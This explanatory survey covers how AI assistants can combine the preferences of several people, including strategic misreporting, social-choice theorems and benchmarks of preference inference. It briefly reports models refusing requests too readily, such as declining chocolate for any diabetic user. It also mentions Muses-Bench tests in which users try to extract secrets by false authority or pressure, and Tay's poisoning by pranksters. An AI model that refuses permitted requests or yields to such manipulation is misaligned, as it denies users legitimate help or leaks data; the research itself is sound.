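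*MORAL* (2022), a method for learning from several reward functions, divides each function by the total reward that its own best policy achieves. This keeps a function with large numbers from dominating the others, but the result depends on where each function's zero point is set. If someone added 100 to all of Archie's drink utilities, his best score would become 112, and dividing by it would shrink the gap between his favourite and least favourite drinks to 0.08. His preferences would then hardly count, even though adding 100 to every drink changes none of his choices.

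A designer could also give everyone an equal budget, such as 100 points to spread over the month's shared decisions. Someone who spends heavily on tonight's drink has less left for tomorrow's film. This gives people equal influence, which may be fair, but equal points mean equal gains only if everyone's wishes add up to the same amount. The form of the budget also affects comparisons between people. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes what a person wants with a weight for each feature of an outcome. It makes either the weights or their squares add up to 1. The two options are equivalent for one person but not across people. Suppose Archie cares only about price, while Ben cares equally about price and speed. Archie's total weight is 1 either way. Ben's is also 1 if the weights add up to 1 (0.5 for each feature),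 but it is 1.41 if the squares do (0.71 for each).

The Nash product needs no common unit because it multiplies people's gains instead of adding them. If Archie's utilities double, every product doubles and the best option stays the same. However, the assistant has to choose a baseline for measuring gains. If both guests would otherwise get nothing, worth 0 to each, tea scores 5 × 8 = 40 and juice scores 4 × 11 = 44. If they would otherwise get water, worth 3 to Archie and 4 to Ben, tea scores 2 × 4 = 8 and juice scores 1 × 7 = 7. The method therefore favours whoever can more easily do without an agreement. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) reports that most attempts to combine values in AI use some form of sum or majority vote instead.

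A majority vote also compares preferences across people, because it gives each person's preference equal weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this maximises total utility if everyone has the same amount at stake, but otherwise each vote has to count in proportion to the voter's stake. If two guests each prefer coffee by one unit and a third prefers tea by three, coffee wins the vote although tea would give the larger total utility.

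*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes negotiated standards, which wouldn't require putting everyone's preferences on a single scale. The paper argues that people are more likely to agree on such standards than on how to compare everyone's preferences. For example, a standard could let copyright holders veto the copying of their work, even if most users would enjoy the copies. If people can't agree and their choices don't affect each other much, each can use a separate assistant. Separate assistants won't settle who gets the last cup of tea, but Archie and Ben could agree to take turns without finding out who wants it more.

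### When the assistant is unsure

Even with a common scale, an assistant usually has only probabilities for what people want. It then has to decide whether to average over the possibilities before or after it looks for the worst-off person. Suppose Archie gets 7 from either of two dishes, X and Y. Ben gets 5 from X, but the assistant thinks he is equally likely to get 10 or 2 from Y.

| Rule | X | Y | Choice |
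|---|---|---|---|
| Maxsum, using the expected total | 12 | 13 | Y |
| Maximin applied to each person's average | 5 | 6 | Y |
| Expected minimum | 5 | 4.5 | X |

Maximin applied to averages selects Y because Ben's average from Y is 6. The expected minimum is the average of what the worse-off person gets in each case. If Ben likes Y, that person is Archie with 7, and if he doesn't, it is Ben with 2, so the expected minimum is 4.5.

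Both versions of maximin conflict with Harsanyi's premises. The assistant estimates that Y is better than X for Ben and no worse for Archie, so the third premise ranks Y above X, but maximising the expected minimum means choosing X. Maximin applied to averages is consistent with the third premise here but violates the expected utility axioms. It ranks a coin toss for the last cup of tea above giving the cup to either man, because the toss gives each of them half the benefit on average.

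The expected minimum seems better when the uncertainty is about a stable taste. Ben already knows whether he likes Y, so he isn't taking a gamble. If he hates it, he will get 2 every time the assistant serves it, even though the average is 6. Averages make more sense when outcomes vary from one occasion to the next and will roughly even out, as when the kitchen sometimes burns Y.

The assistant could also ask Ben first. If he likes Y, it serves Y and the minimum is 7. If not, it serves X and the minimum is 5. Assuming he tells the truth, asking raises the expected minimum from 5 to 6 and the expected total from 13 to 14.5. If the delay reduces each man's enjoyment by 0.9, whether to ask depends on the rule. The expected minimum is 5.1, still slightly higher than without asking, but the expected total falls to 12.7, so an assistant that follows maxsum should serve Y without asking.

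Uncertainty about the scale is harder to remove. In the example of the last cup of tea, suppose the assistant thinks Ben's b is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.1. Tea is then worth either one or four units more to him than coffee, or 2.5 on average. If Archie's gain is one unit, maxsum gives the tea to Ben. But the designer chose the probabilities for b, and no number of choices between tea and coffee would show that they were wrong.

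### When people expect different things

The people an assistant serves may also disagree about facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that Harsanyi's fixed weights can then leave everyone expecting a worse result. The paper looks for Pareto-optimal policies, which can't be improved for one person without making things worse for another.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both would therefore choose the second plan before seeing the cake.

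A robot with fixed weights can't follow this plan. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds of the total, it splits the cake whatever the colour. If her weight is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. To be Pareto-optimal, the robot must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and change their weights as it learns more:

current weight ∝ starting weight × probability the person gave to what the robot has seen

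The robot updates the weights much as Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of hypotheses. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from splitting it. If they disagreed less, with each only 60% sure, a red cake would raise Alice's weight to 0.6. Giving her all of it would then score 18, less than splitting it, so the robot would still share.

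Over time, however, mild disagreements add up. Suppose the robot makes ten separate observations, and Alice had given each a probability of 60% while Bob had given it 40%. Her weight would then be about 58 times his, or 98% of the total. If they had held the same beliefs, the weights would have stayed where they started, which is Harsanyi's result. Critch and Russell's theorem doesn't determine the starting weights either, so it doesn't remove the need to compare people.

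The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. It also assumes that they choose the policy before the robot sees anything. Critch and Russell acknowledge that someone who has lost the bet might not want to uphold the deal.

Some people find this shift in weights unfair because Bob still likes cake just as much but loses it for being wrong about a colour. In a family or a country, the same rule would give more and more influence to those who predict events best, and they often predict better because they have had more education or better access to information. Although well-informed people's forecasts deserve more trust, their knowledge is a poor reason to give their wishes more weight.

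Alice and Bob's agreement is also weaker evidence for the plan than it looks. Each expects 27 units, a total of 54, but the cake can provide at most 40. The plan always produces a total of 30, while splitting the cake produces 40. A robot that thought the colours equally likely would expect each person to get 15 from the plan. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. On this view, the assistant should defer to Alice and Bob only on their preferences and use its own evidence about the cake.

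Critch and Russell's reason for respecting people's beliefs is practical. Someone who trusts their own forecasts may refuse to share an assistant that ignores those forecasts. Critch and Russell worry most about nations that can't agree on how to run a powerful AI system together and race to build their own, with less time to make each one safe. A bet that both sides understand and accept could then be better than no agreement. The case for a bet is much weaker if a household assistant uses people's beliefs to decide who should lose influence and never tells them they have made a bet.

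## Can an assistant learn the truth when people gain by exaggerating?

An assistant that combines several people's preferences gives each of them a reason to misstate their own. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in a model with one machine and several people whose utilities differ. As in the single-person assistance game, the machine has to learn these utilities by watching what people do. It tries to maximise the sum of these utilities, but each person cares only about their own.

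When an assistant serves one person, that person benefits from teaching it their true preferences. But an assistant serving several people aims for a compromise, and one of them may get a better result by misleading it about what they want. Behaviour meant to do this is called a strategic demonstration.

### Three people and a thermostat

Suppose three flatmates want their living room at 20, 21 and 24 degrees. Each sets the thermostat for an evening to show the assistant what they like, and the assistant then keeps the room at the average of the three settings. If all three are honest, the average is 21.7 degrees. But if the third person sets the dial to 31, the average is 24, which is what she wants. She can find that setting by multiplying her target by three and subtracting the other two settings: 3 × 24 − 20 − 21 = 31.

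Fickinger and colleagues show that almost the same subtraction works against feature matching, a widely used way of learning from demonstrations. The learner describes behaviour by its features, such as how long someone spends in each kind of place, and looks for a reward function that would produce the average features of all the demonstrations. A strategic person takes the features she wants the machine's behaviour to have, multiplies them by the number of people and subtracts everyone else's features. She then looks for the behaviour whose features come closest to the result. A computer can find this behaviour in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The best lie is therefore easier to compute than researchers had hoped it would be in systems like this.

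Whether misleading the assistant helps someone depends on who else is teaching it. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, simulated someone who valued two features of a small grid world. She did best by being honest when the other person cared only about one of those features, but a misleading path was better for her when the other person cared only about a third feature.

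The other flatmates can exaggerate too. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when everyone responds as well as possible to an averaging rule. If they all want different results, everyone except at most one person chooses one end of the scale or the other. On a dial that runs from 10 to 30, the flatmates set 10, 23 and 30, and the average is 21. An assistant that believed these settings would conclude that the first person likes a room at 10 degrees. On a dial from 18 to 30, the same flatmates with the same tastes set 18, 18 and 30, and the average is 22. They don't need to know each other's real wishes to arrive at these settings, because they can take turns adjusting to the settings they see.

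### What Gibbard proved

A better formula than the average wouldn't solve the problem in general. Call a procedure straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. In 1978 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a theorem about procedures that may involve chance. Fickinger and colleagues apply it to machines that learn from demonstrations. If people may have any preferences, the only straightforward procedures are rules of these two kinds, or lotteries between them:

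- rules that allow only two possible outcomes;
- rules under which one person chooses from a fixed set of options.

Nobody gains by lying under these rules. If the thermostat can only be at 20 or 24, backing the temperature you like less can't help you. If one person chooses, she has no compromise to distort. The flatmates could also draw a name from a hat and let that person set the dial, which gives nobody a reason to lie but leaves them much less comfortable overall than a compromise would. Suppose each person's loss is the square of the distance between the temperature they get and the one they want. Setting the dial to the average of the three honest requests gives a total loss of 8.7, while drawing a name gives 17.3 on average, twice as much.

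The theorem assumes that people may have any preferences, that no money changes hands, and that a demonstration matters only because of its effect on the machine. Researchers have tried to get around it by dropping each of these assumptions.

### Living with what one demonstrates

Fickinger and colleagues drop the last assumption. In what they call a collegial mechanism, people have to live with what they demonstrate, so each of them tries to maximise:

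weight × (utility of the demonstration) + (utility of what the machine then does)

The weight is how much the demonstration matters to the person compared with the machine's later behaviour. The paper's real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from the messages people sent it. Pranksters had nothing to lose by sending extreme messages, and in less than 24 hours they had taught it to make racist comments. The researchers argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts.

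The third flatmate also has to sit in the room she heats. An evening at 31 degrees would give her a loss of 49, and bringing the later average up to 24 would reduce her loss by only 5.4. If she weighs the demonstration and the result equally, her best setting is 24.7.

| Weight on the demonstration | Her best setting | Resulting average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.0 | 24.0 |
| 0.1 | 27.7 | 22.9 |
| 1 | 24.7 | 21.9 |
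| 10 | 24.1 | 21.7 |

If all three respond this way with a weight of 1, they set 19.4, 20.8 and 24.8. The exaggerations cancel out and the average is 21.7 again, although nobody was honest. This cancellation depends on squared losses and equal weights.

The paper also gives the weight needed to make every procedure straightforward. If all rewards are whole numbers, a weight greater than M is enough, where M is the highest reward for any step. Any demonstration other than a person's favourite then loses her at least one unit, which the weight turns into a bigger loss than anything she could gain from the machine. The argument is clear when each person demonstrates a single action. Over a task with many steps, the machine's behaviour could be worth more than M in total, so the weight would apparently have to be larger. If rewards can be fractions, the weight must be greater than M/γ, where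 γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. A dial that moves smoothly has no such gap, because 24.01 degrees is almost as good as 24, so the third flatmate will exaggerate a little however large the weight is.

A smaller weight can still help. Fickinger and colleagues consider three voters and three options, where the option with the most votes wins and ties break at random. Suppose a voter's utilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two voters have each chosen a different one of the options she likes less. An honest vote makes a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, while voting for her second choice gets her 0.4. If she also has to live with the option she votes for, with a weight of 1, switching gains her 0.07 from the result but loses her 0.1 from the vote, so she votes honestly. Across all possible utilities that add up to 1, the share for which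 a voter could gain by misrepresenting her preferences falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The earlier paper describes the fall as 1/9, but working through the condition for a profitable lie supports the later figures.

The main weakness of this solution is that designers can't always choose the weight. People are more tempted to mislead an assistant when it will act on what it learns for longer. If the flatmates live with their own settings for one week and the assistant's for the next ten, the weight is about 0.1, and the third person sets 27.7. In the researchers' grid world, the strategic person became honest only when the weight was above 100.

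### Taking turns at the controls

Fickinger and colleagues' earlier paper studies this trade-off in a version of the game based on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about choosing repeatedly between options. Each person knows how much they value each option. In every round, the robot either picks an option itself or lets one person pick. It sees which option was picked, but not how much anyone values it.

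The robot can serve one perfectly rational person with no loss by watching her choose and then copying her. When it serves several people, it can fall short of the highest total value to them by the same amount in every round, even if they are all honest. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would ever demonstrate it, so honest demonstrations of people's favourites aren't enough to find a good compromise.

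Longer demonstrations make lying less attractive. If someone's best option is worth 0.5 and her next best 0.4, the paper's theorem implies that in a demonstration of more than 50 turns, she always does worse by being honest less than 90% of the time than by being fully honest. Each person would need that many turns before the robot makes one decision for the group.

The researchers also designed a procedure that gets people to reveal their whole ranking. The robot carries out a person's choice only if she hasn't chosen it before, so an impatient person works down her list from the top. The robot gives more points to options that people choose earlier. For its final choice, it picks uniformly at random half the time and otherwise picks each option with probability proportional to its points. With M options, the best possible total is at most √(M log M) times what this procedure achieves on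 average, up to a constant factor. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it is little help in predicting ordinary results. In the example above, the robot would choose the middle option about 30% of the time, slightly less often than if it had ignored everyone and picked at random.

### The median rule

If the assistant uses the median setting instead of the average, it sets the thermostat to 21 and nobody gains by lying. The median stays at 21 whether the third person demonstrates 24 or 31. If she demonstrates 18, the median falls to 20, which is worse for her.

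This gets around Gibbard's theorem by restricting preferences. Each person must have one favourite point on a single scale and like other points less the further they are from it in either direction. These are called single-peaked preferences. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980, as Li and colleagues recount, that with such preferences the procedures that never reward lying are exactly the generalised medians, in which a designer may add fixed votes. For example, adding two votes for 22 would make the flatmates' median 22 without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate.

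The median doesn't reflect how far the outvoted people's wishes are from it. If the third person were ill and needed 28 degrees, the assistant would still choose 21. Even with the original wishes, the median's total squared loss is 10, compared with 8.7 for an average of honest reports. Li and colleagues say many organisations knowingly accept some cheating and keep using averages, because averages give better estimates, take account of outliers and are easier to explain.

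People also have to realise that honesty is their best strategy. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) shows that this isn't "obvious" in median voting with three or more voters. Someone who doesn't think through each case may notice that honesty sometimes leads to a bad result and lying sometimes leads to a good one, and so exaggerate for no benefit.

The rule is harder to use when a decision has several parts. If three people each want to spend all of a £100 budget on something different, the median for every item is zero. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) points out that separate medians fail when the amounts must add up to a fixed total. Another way to extend the rule is to use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's wishes. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) shows that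 people can sometimes gain a lot by misreporting their wishes, though it suggests that such strong incentives are unlikely in practice. Fickinger and colleagues reject the restriction to single-peaked preferences, because real tasks often have several good solutions with worse ones in between.

### Making people pay

Another approach is to charge people for the effect they have on others. The best-known version is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, or VCG. Suppose each unit of squared loss is worth £1 to every flatmate. Without the third person, the assistant would choose 20.5 degrees, and the other two would lose £0.50 between them. With her honest setting, it chooses 21.7 and they lose £3.22, so she pays the difference, £2.72. If she demonstrates 31, it chooses 24 and they lose £25. She is better off being honest, because she would then pay £24.50 to avoid a loss of £5.44.

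Unlike the median, this rule still picks the temperature with the lowest total loss. But it requires a pound to be worth the same to everyone, and £24.50 may matter little to a rich flatmate. The payments also have to go to someone outside the flat, since returning them carelessly could give the flatmates a reason to lie again. And few people would want to be charged each time they disagreed about the heating. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends such payments to decisions made over time, but in that setting honesty is guaranteed to be a person's best choice only if everyone else is honest too.

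### Do people mislead machines?

People change their behaviour when they know that a machine is learning from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. Some read that the algorithm mainly used "likes" and "dislikes", and they clicked those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who read that it mainly used listening time. Nearly half said they did similar things in daily life, and some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many of the same kind. However, these listeners were trying to help a recommender serve them, and they weren't competing with anyone.

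Other people change their behavior to teach an AI to be fair. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People who thought they were training an AI favored fair splits more strongly, even at a cost to themselves. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each. The result is a problem for collegial mechanisms, because these people gave up real money to demonstrate choices they would not otherwise have made.

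People also act on guesses about what a machine will reward. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that candidates presented themselves as more analytical when they thought an AI was assessing them, because they believed it would favour analytical people.

None of these studies put several people with conflicting wishes in front of one assistant, so they don't show how often flatmates would exaggerate. They do show that an assistant can't assume people behave the same way whether or not it is watching. People might also use software to work out how to exaggerate. In an exploratory analysis, *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that language-model agents with full information could gain by misreporting under one manipulable matching rule, but that their lies often backfired under a more complicated one.

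### Strategic feedback to language models

Companies train language models on many people's judgments of which answer is better, so the raters are in a similar position to the flatmates. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. One rater cares only about humour and another only about accuracy. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on humour and 0 on accuracy. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as she likes humour, she cancels out the second rater's concern for accuracy and B wins. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

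The paper proves that a single strategic rater can make an existing method's results almost arbitrarily bad. It also uses Gibbard's work to show that, without further assumptions, a method that never rewards lying can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total for k raters, or a tenth for ten raters. Both are worst-case results, and the paper doesn't measure how much real raters lie.

Their own method estimates how much each rater cares about each feature, then takes the median across raters for each one, allowing for errors in the estimates. Raters can still gain by lying because of those errors, but the limit on that gain roughly halves when each rater judges four times as many examples. The method also assumes that the model can vary each feature independently of the others. That assumption fails when a model can only become more accurate by becoming less funny, for the same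 reason that separate medians fail for a budget.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the exception for two outcomes in Gibbard's theorem. It treats a model's job as a long series of choices between two answers and lets people vote on each one. If a person's total utility is the sum over these choices, she has no reason to vote dishonestly on any of them. But the votes must leave out how strongly people feel, since counting intensity would reward exaggeration, so like any majority vote, this method can miss the option with the highest total utility. The paper also shows that following one randomly chosen person gives people no reason to be dishonest, and that a single model can have the same average effect. Nobody has yet fully described which procedures have this property in this setting.

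When people's answers can be checked later, an assistant can instead rely more on those who have been accurate. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation service that asks drivers whether a road is congested and later compares their answers with data from road sensors. The service gives more weight to drivers who turn out to be right. They prove that answering honestly is then each driver's best strategy, and that the total error grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. With the median, it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because the median never gives full credit to the most accurate driver. This method works for facts but not for tastes, since no sensor can check whether someone really wanted the room at 24 degrees.

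All these methods assume that the designer has chosen a rule for combining what people want, but an assistant that takes requests in a shared conversation may not have one. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that models trained to serve a single user may favor whoever words their request most assertively. The third flatmate could then get their way without touching the dial.

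## How well do language-model assistants infer preferences, for one user and for several?

A language-model assistant usually has far more evidence of what its user wants than three cups of tea. It may have months of her messages, bookings and purchases, and it can ask her questions in plain English. However, nobody gives it a list of the possible drinks or a value of b. To measure how well such assistants infer preferences, researchers test them on invented users, whose preferences are known because the researchers chose them.

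### The usual restaurant

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a simulated iPhone. The phone belongs to an invented user, Jordan Avery, and each agent starts with a record of 3,051 things Jordan has done on it. Jordan then makes a request such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent should infer the restaurant from the record, but it should ask what time to book and for how many people, because the record doesn't show either. Another language model plays Jordan and answers only what the agent asks.

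For each missing detail in the 130 tasks, the researchers decided in advance whether the agent should infer it or ask. An agent that just counts past choices will get some tasks wrong. For example, Jordan has mostly flown in window seats, but all the recent flights were in aisle seats. An agent succeeds at a task only if it gets everything right. The table shows four of the seven agents.

| Agent | Operations completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Ask-only details it asked about | Whole task right |
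|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 47.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 30.0% |

All seven agents were better at operating the phone than at giving Jordan what Jordan wanted, and they did worst on details they had to ask about. Kimi K3 got 39.3% of these details right although it asked about only 15.9% of them. The two percentages are averaged differently, but the wide gap suggests that it often guessed correctly. The researchers had tried to prevent correct guesses by choosing answers that differed from the app's default setting where they could.

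Telling the agents to ask more solves only part of the problem. When Ning and colleagues added a separate phase for clarifying questions, the agents found out more and completed more tasks, but a larger share of their questions was unnecessary. Even without this phase, about a third of what Claude Opus 5 asked for was irrelevant, already in the record, or something it had already asked for. An agent that calculated the value of information, as in the example of the guest's drink, would ask Jordan about the time but not the restaurant.

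The scores for inferable details may be somewhat inflated. Where the evidence for one of Jordan's habits was weak or mixed, the researchers edited the record until it supported a clear preference. Real people's records aren't edited this way. In addition, all 130 tasks concern one invented person.

### Hints in messages and conversations

*P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence that is harder to interpret. It contains 100 invented people who reflect the population of the United States, each with a detailed life story. Generated messages and calendar entries hint at facts about each person without stating them. For instance, pharmacy visits might point to an illness that no message names. Each fact has at least two clues, mixed in with ordinary chatter and sometimes with misleading details about somebody else.

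The models answered questions about these people, including what had recently changed in their lives and why they kept their routines. They also responded to requests that might conflict with a person's circumstances, such as a user with diabetes asking the assistant to buy chocolate. The cheaper models scored between 48% and 62% overall, and a stronger model scored 75.5%. But when the models answered every question three times, the cheaper ones got full marks all three times on fewer than 20% of questions, and the stronger one on 34.7%.

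Brown and colleagues interpret this as inconsistency, but the marking probably explains part of it. If the stronger model had got full marks on 75.5% of independent attempts, it would have got full marks three times in a row on at least 43% of the questions (0.755 × 0.755 × 0.755). The overall score seems to include credit for partly correct answers. The errors also suggest this, since 81% of the imperfect answers about changes in someone's life left out a fact about their current situation. The models often found relevant evidence but didn't use all of it.

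When a request conflicted with a user's circumstances, the most common error was failing to recognise the problem, which accounted for 37.5% of failures. Another 13.6% came from refusing too readily. For example, an assistant would be refusing too readily if it wouldn't buy chocolate for any user with diabetes, since the chocolate might be a present.

Models can also find out people's preferences by talking to them. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tested this with three tasks and found that models generally could, though their success varied considerably with the task. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both played the user and judged the results, so the tests don't show how well models would do with real people, who may be vague or change the subject.

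Two other benchmarks deal with preferences that aren't fixed. *CUPID* (2025) gives a model past conversations and tests whether it can infer what the same user wants in different contexts. One of its invented users wants complex procedures broken into tiny numbered steps, with a check after each major section. In *AcCoRD* (2026), preferences can change while the agent is working on the task. An assistant that had learned only that its guest drinks coffee would fail the first kind of test if she wanted tea before an important meeting, and the second if she changed her mind while the kettle was boiling.

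*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 models noticed needs that a user had implied but not stated. Its 198 dialogues contain 624 points at which a model could do this. Offering something useful after finishing the task was one of the hard parts, and a model's results on six standard benchmarks poorly predicted how well it would do.

Models also tend to describe people's preferences too broadly. If an assistant concludes that its guest "likes hot drinks", the description will fit every choice she makes, but the assistant still won't know whether to bring tea or coffee. In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues address this by having a model split its description of a user into separate preferences, check them against several examples of the user's behaviour, and revise them repeatedly. They report improvements over existing methods of 66.2% in a simple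 grid world and 41.0% in a text-based test.

### Adding inverse planning to a language model

A designer can also let the language model do the guessing and leave the arithmetic to Bayes' rule. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, did this in three steps:

1. The language model lists what the person might want, with a probability for each possibility.
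2. For each possibility, it estimates how likely the person would be to take each available action.
3. When the person acts, the program uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities.

This removes one of the main limitations of the food-truck model, which required researchers to write out every possible preference by hand. The hybrid method's first test closely resembled the food-truck experiment. A diner starts in a room and can see only a Chinese restaurant. The diner walks on until a Japanese restaurant comes into view, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. The best explanation is that the diner likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican.

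The hybrid method, using GPT-4o as its language model, gave this explanation a probability of 48.4%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly, it gave the explanation only 1.2%, less than the 5% it would have had if all 20 possible explanations were equally likely. Getting GPT-4o to go through the same reasoning in a single prompt raised the figure to 11.9%. When the researchers changed the story so that the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner still turned back, the hybrid method correctly lowered the probability of the same explanation to 0.3%.

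Gelpí and colleagues then compared seven language models with an exact calculation on ten different walks. With GPT-4o, the hybrid method's answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the exact ones. No model's answers correlated significantly with the exact ones when it was asked directly or simply told to think step by step. Smaller models tended to benefit more from having ordinary software do the final calculation, because they often got the arithmetic wrong.

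In a more open-ended test, Carol is planning a surprise dinner for her colleague Alice and watches what she eats on four occasions. Alice chooses Thai food once and eats something else the other three times because she is ill or has little choice. The hybrid method gave a combined probability of 37.1% to Alice's real tastes, Thai and Indian food. GPT-4o alone gave them 4.7% and put 62.2% on explanations in which she likes plain or comforting food, a mistake people avoid when they consider what else was available.

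The method was less accurate at inferring what someone wanted when that person had false beliefs. On 300 questions about what someone searching a flat was looking for, it answered 67.5% correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. When the searcher was mistaken about where things were, the method answered 46.6% correctly, compared with 76.7% for people.

These models are now two or more years old, and newer ones may need less help. But in the hybrid method, Bayes' rule can only weigh preferences that the language model has listed, and better arithmetic won't change that. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a model may suggest stereotypes. If it suggests that a user from Naples wants Italian food, the calculation will start from that assumption.

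### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

An assistant can describe someone's goal correctly and still do the wrong thing. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) measured both describing a goal and acting on it, using the puzzle of coloured keys, locked doors and gems that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used. In one scenario, a player walks up to a red door and asks for the red key. A yellow door is behind the red one, so a helpful partner brings the yellow key too.

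The researchers tested three language models on 20 scenarios, once with two worked examples and once with seven. They also tested 52 people.

| Who answered | Identified the player's goal | Planned the right steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, two examples | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, seven examples | 85% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, two examples | 60% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, seven examples | 80% | 70% |
| People | 80% | 71% |

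Saad and colleagues conclude that the models given seven examples performed about as well as people. However, the people had received the same information as the models given two examples. With two examples, GPT-4o identified the goal in half of the scenarios, compared with four-fifths for people. With seven, it scored five percentage points higher than people, a difference of one scenario out of 20.

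Everyone in the table found planning harder than identifying the goal. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap in a simulated household, where several agents share a task but each sees only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. To succeed, an agent has to work out what its partners don't know and tell them in time. Afterwards the researchers asked the agents what their partners knew. On the harder half of the 300 tasks, seven leading models answered 45% of these questions correctly on average, but none completed any task in all three attempts.

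On the easier half, however, Gemini-Pro completed the task in 39.2% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly, so it was better at acting than at answering. On the harder half, it completed 6.7% and answered 63.3% correctly. Juneja and colleagues generated the harder tasks mostly from examples that models had already failed to complete, which helps explain the low completion rate. The tests also concern what partners know, not what they want. The results are good evidence that one ability doesn't guarantee the other, but weak evidence about which is less developed.

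### One user and one reward

Most language models learn to serve one user at a time. The conversations they train on have one slot each for the developer's instructions, the user and the assistant. As *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* explains, when several people share an assistant, the software usually puts all their messages in the user slot with a name in front of each. The model then has to work out from the text alone that these are different people with different wishes and rights.

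Training on human feedback makes the same simplification. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the training process fits a single reward for each answer:

P(raters prefer answer A) = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

This is the noisy-rational formula for two options with b = 1. Suppose six of ten raters strongly prefer A and the other four strongly prefer B. The formula gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B. It would give the same result if all ten raters were nearly indifferent and each picked A 60% of the time. The assistant learns that A is slightly better, but not that four people strongly disagreed.

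### Whose instructions count

Yang and colleagues used their benchmark, Muses-Bench, to test how 26 models handle several users. Its three kinds of task are set mostly in invented companies.

In the first, people with different levels of authority give instructions that may conflict. A chief executive might tell the assistant to halt work on a new model and draft an announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue the work and post updates on his blog. The assistant has to choose which instructions to follow and carry them out exactly. In the second, the assistant guards confidential information such as salaries, which some users are allowed to see and others try to get by claiming authority they don't have, applying pressure or playing a role. In the third, it arranges a meeting by finding out when everyone is free.

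| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

All scores are out of 100. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had the highest average and was the best at arranging meetings, but it failed at about one meeting in five.

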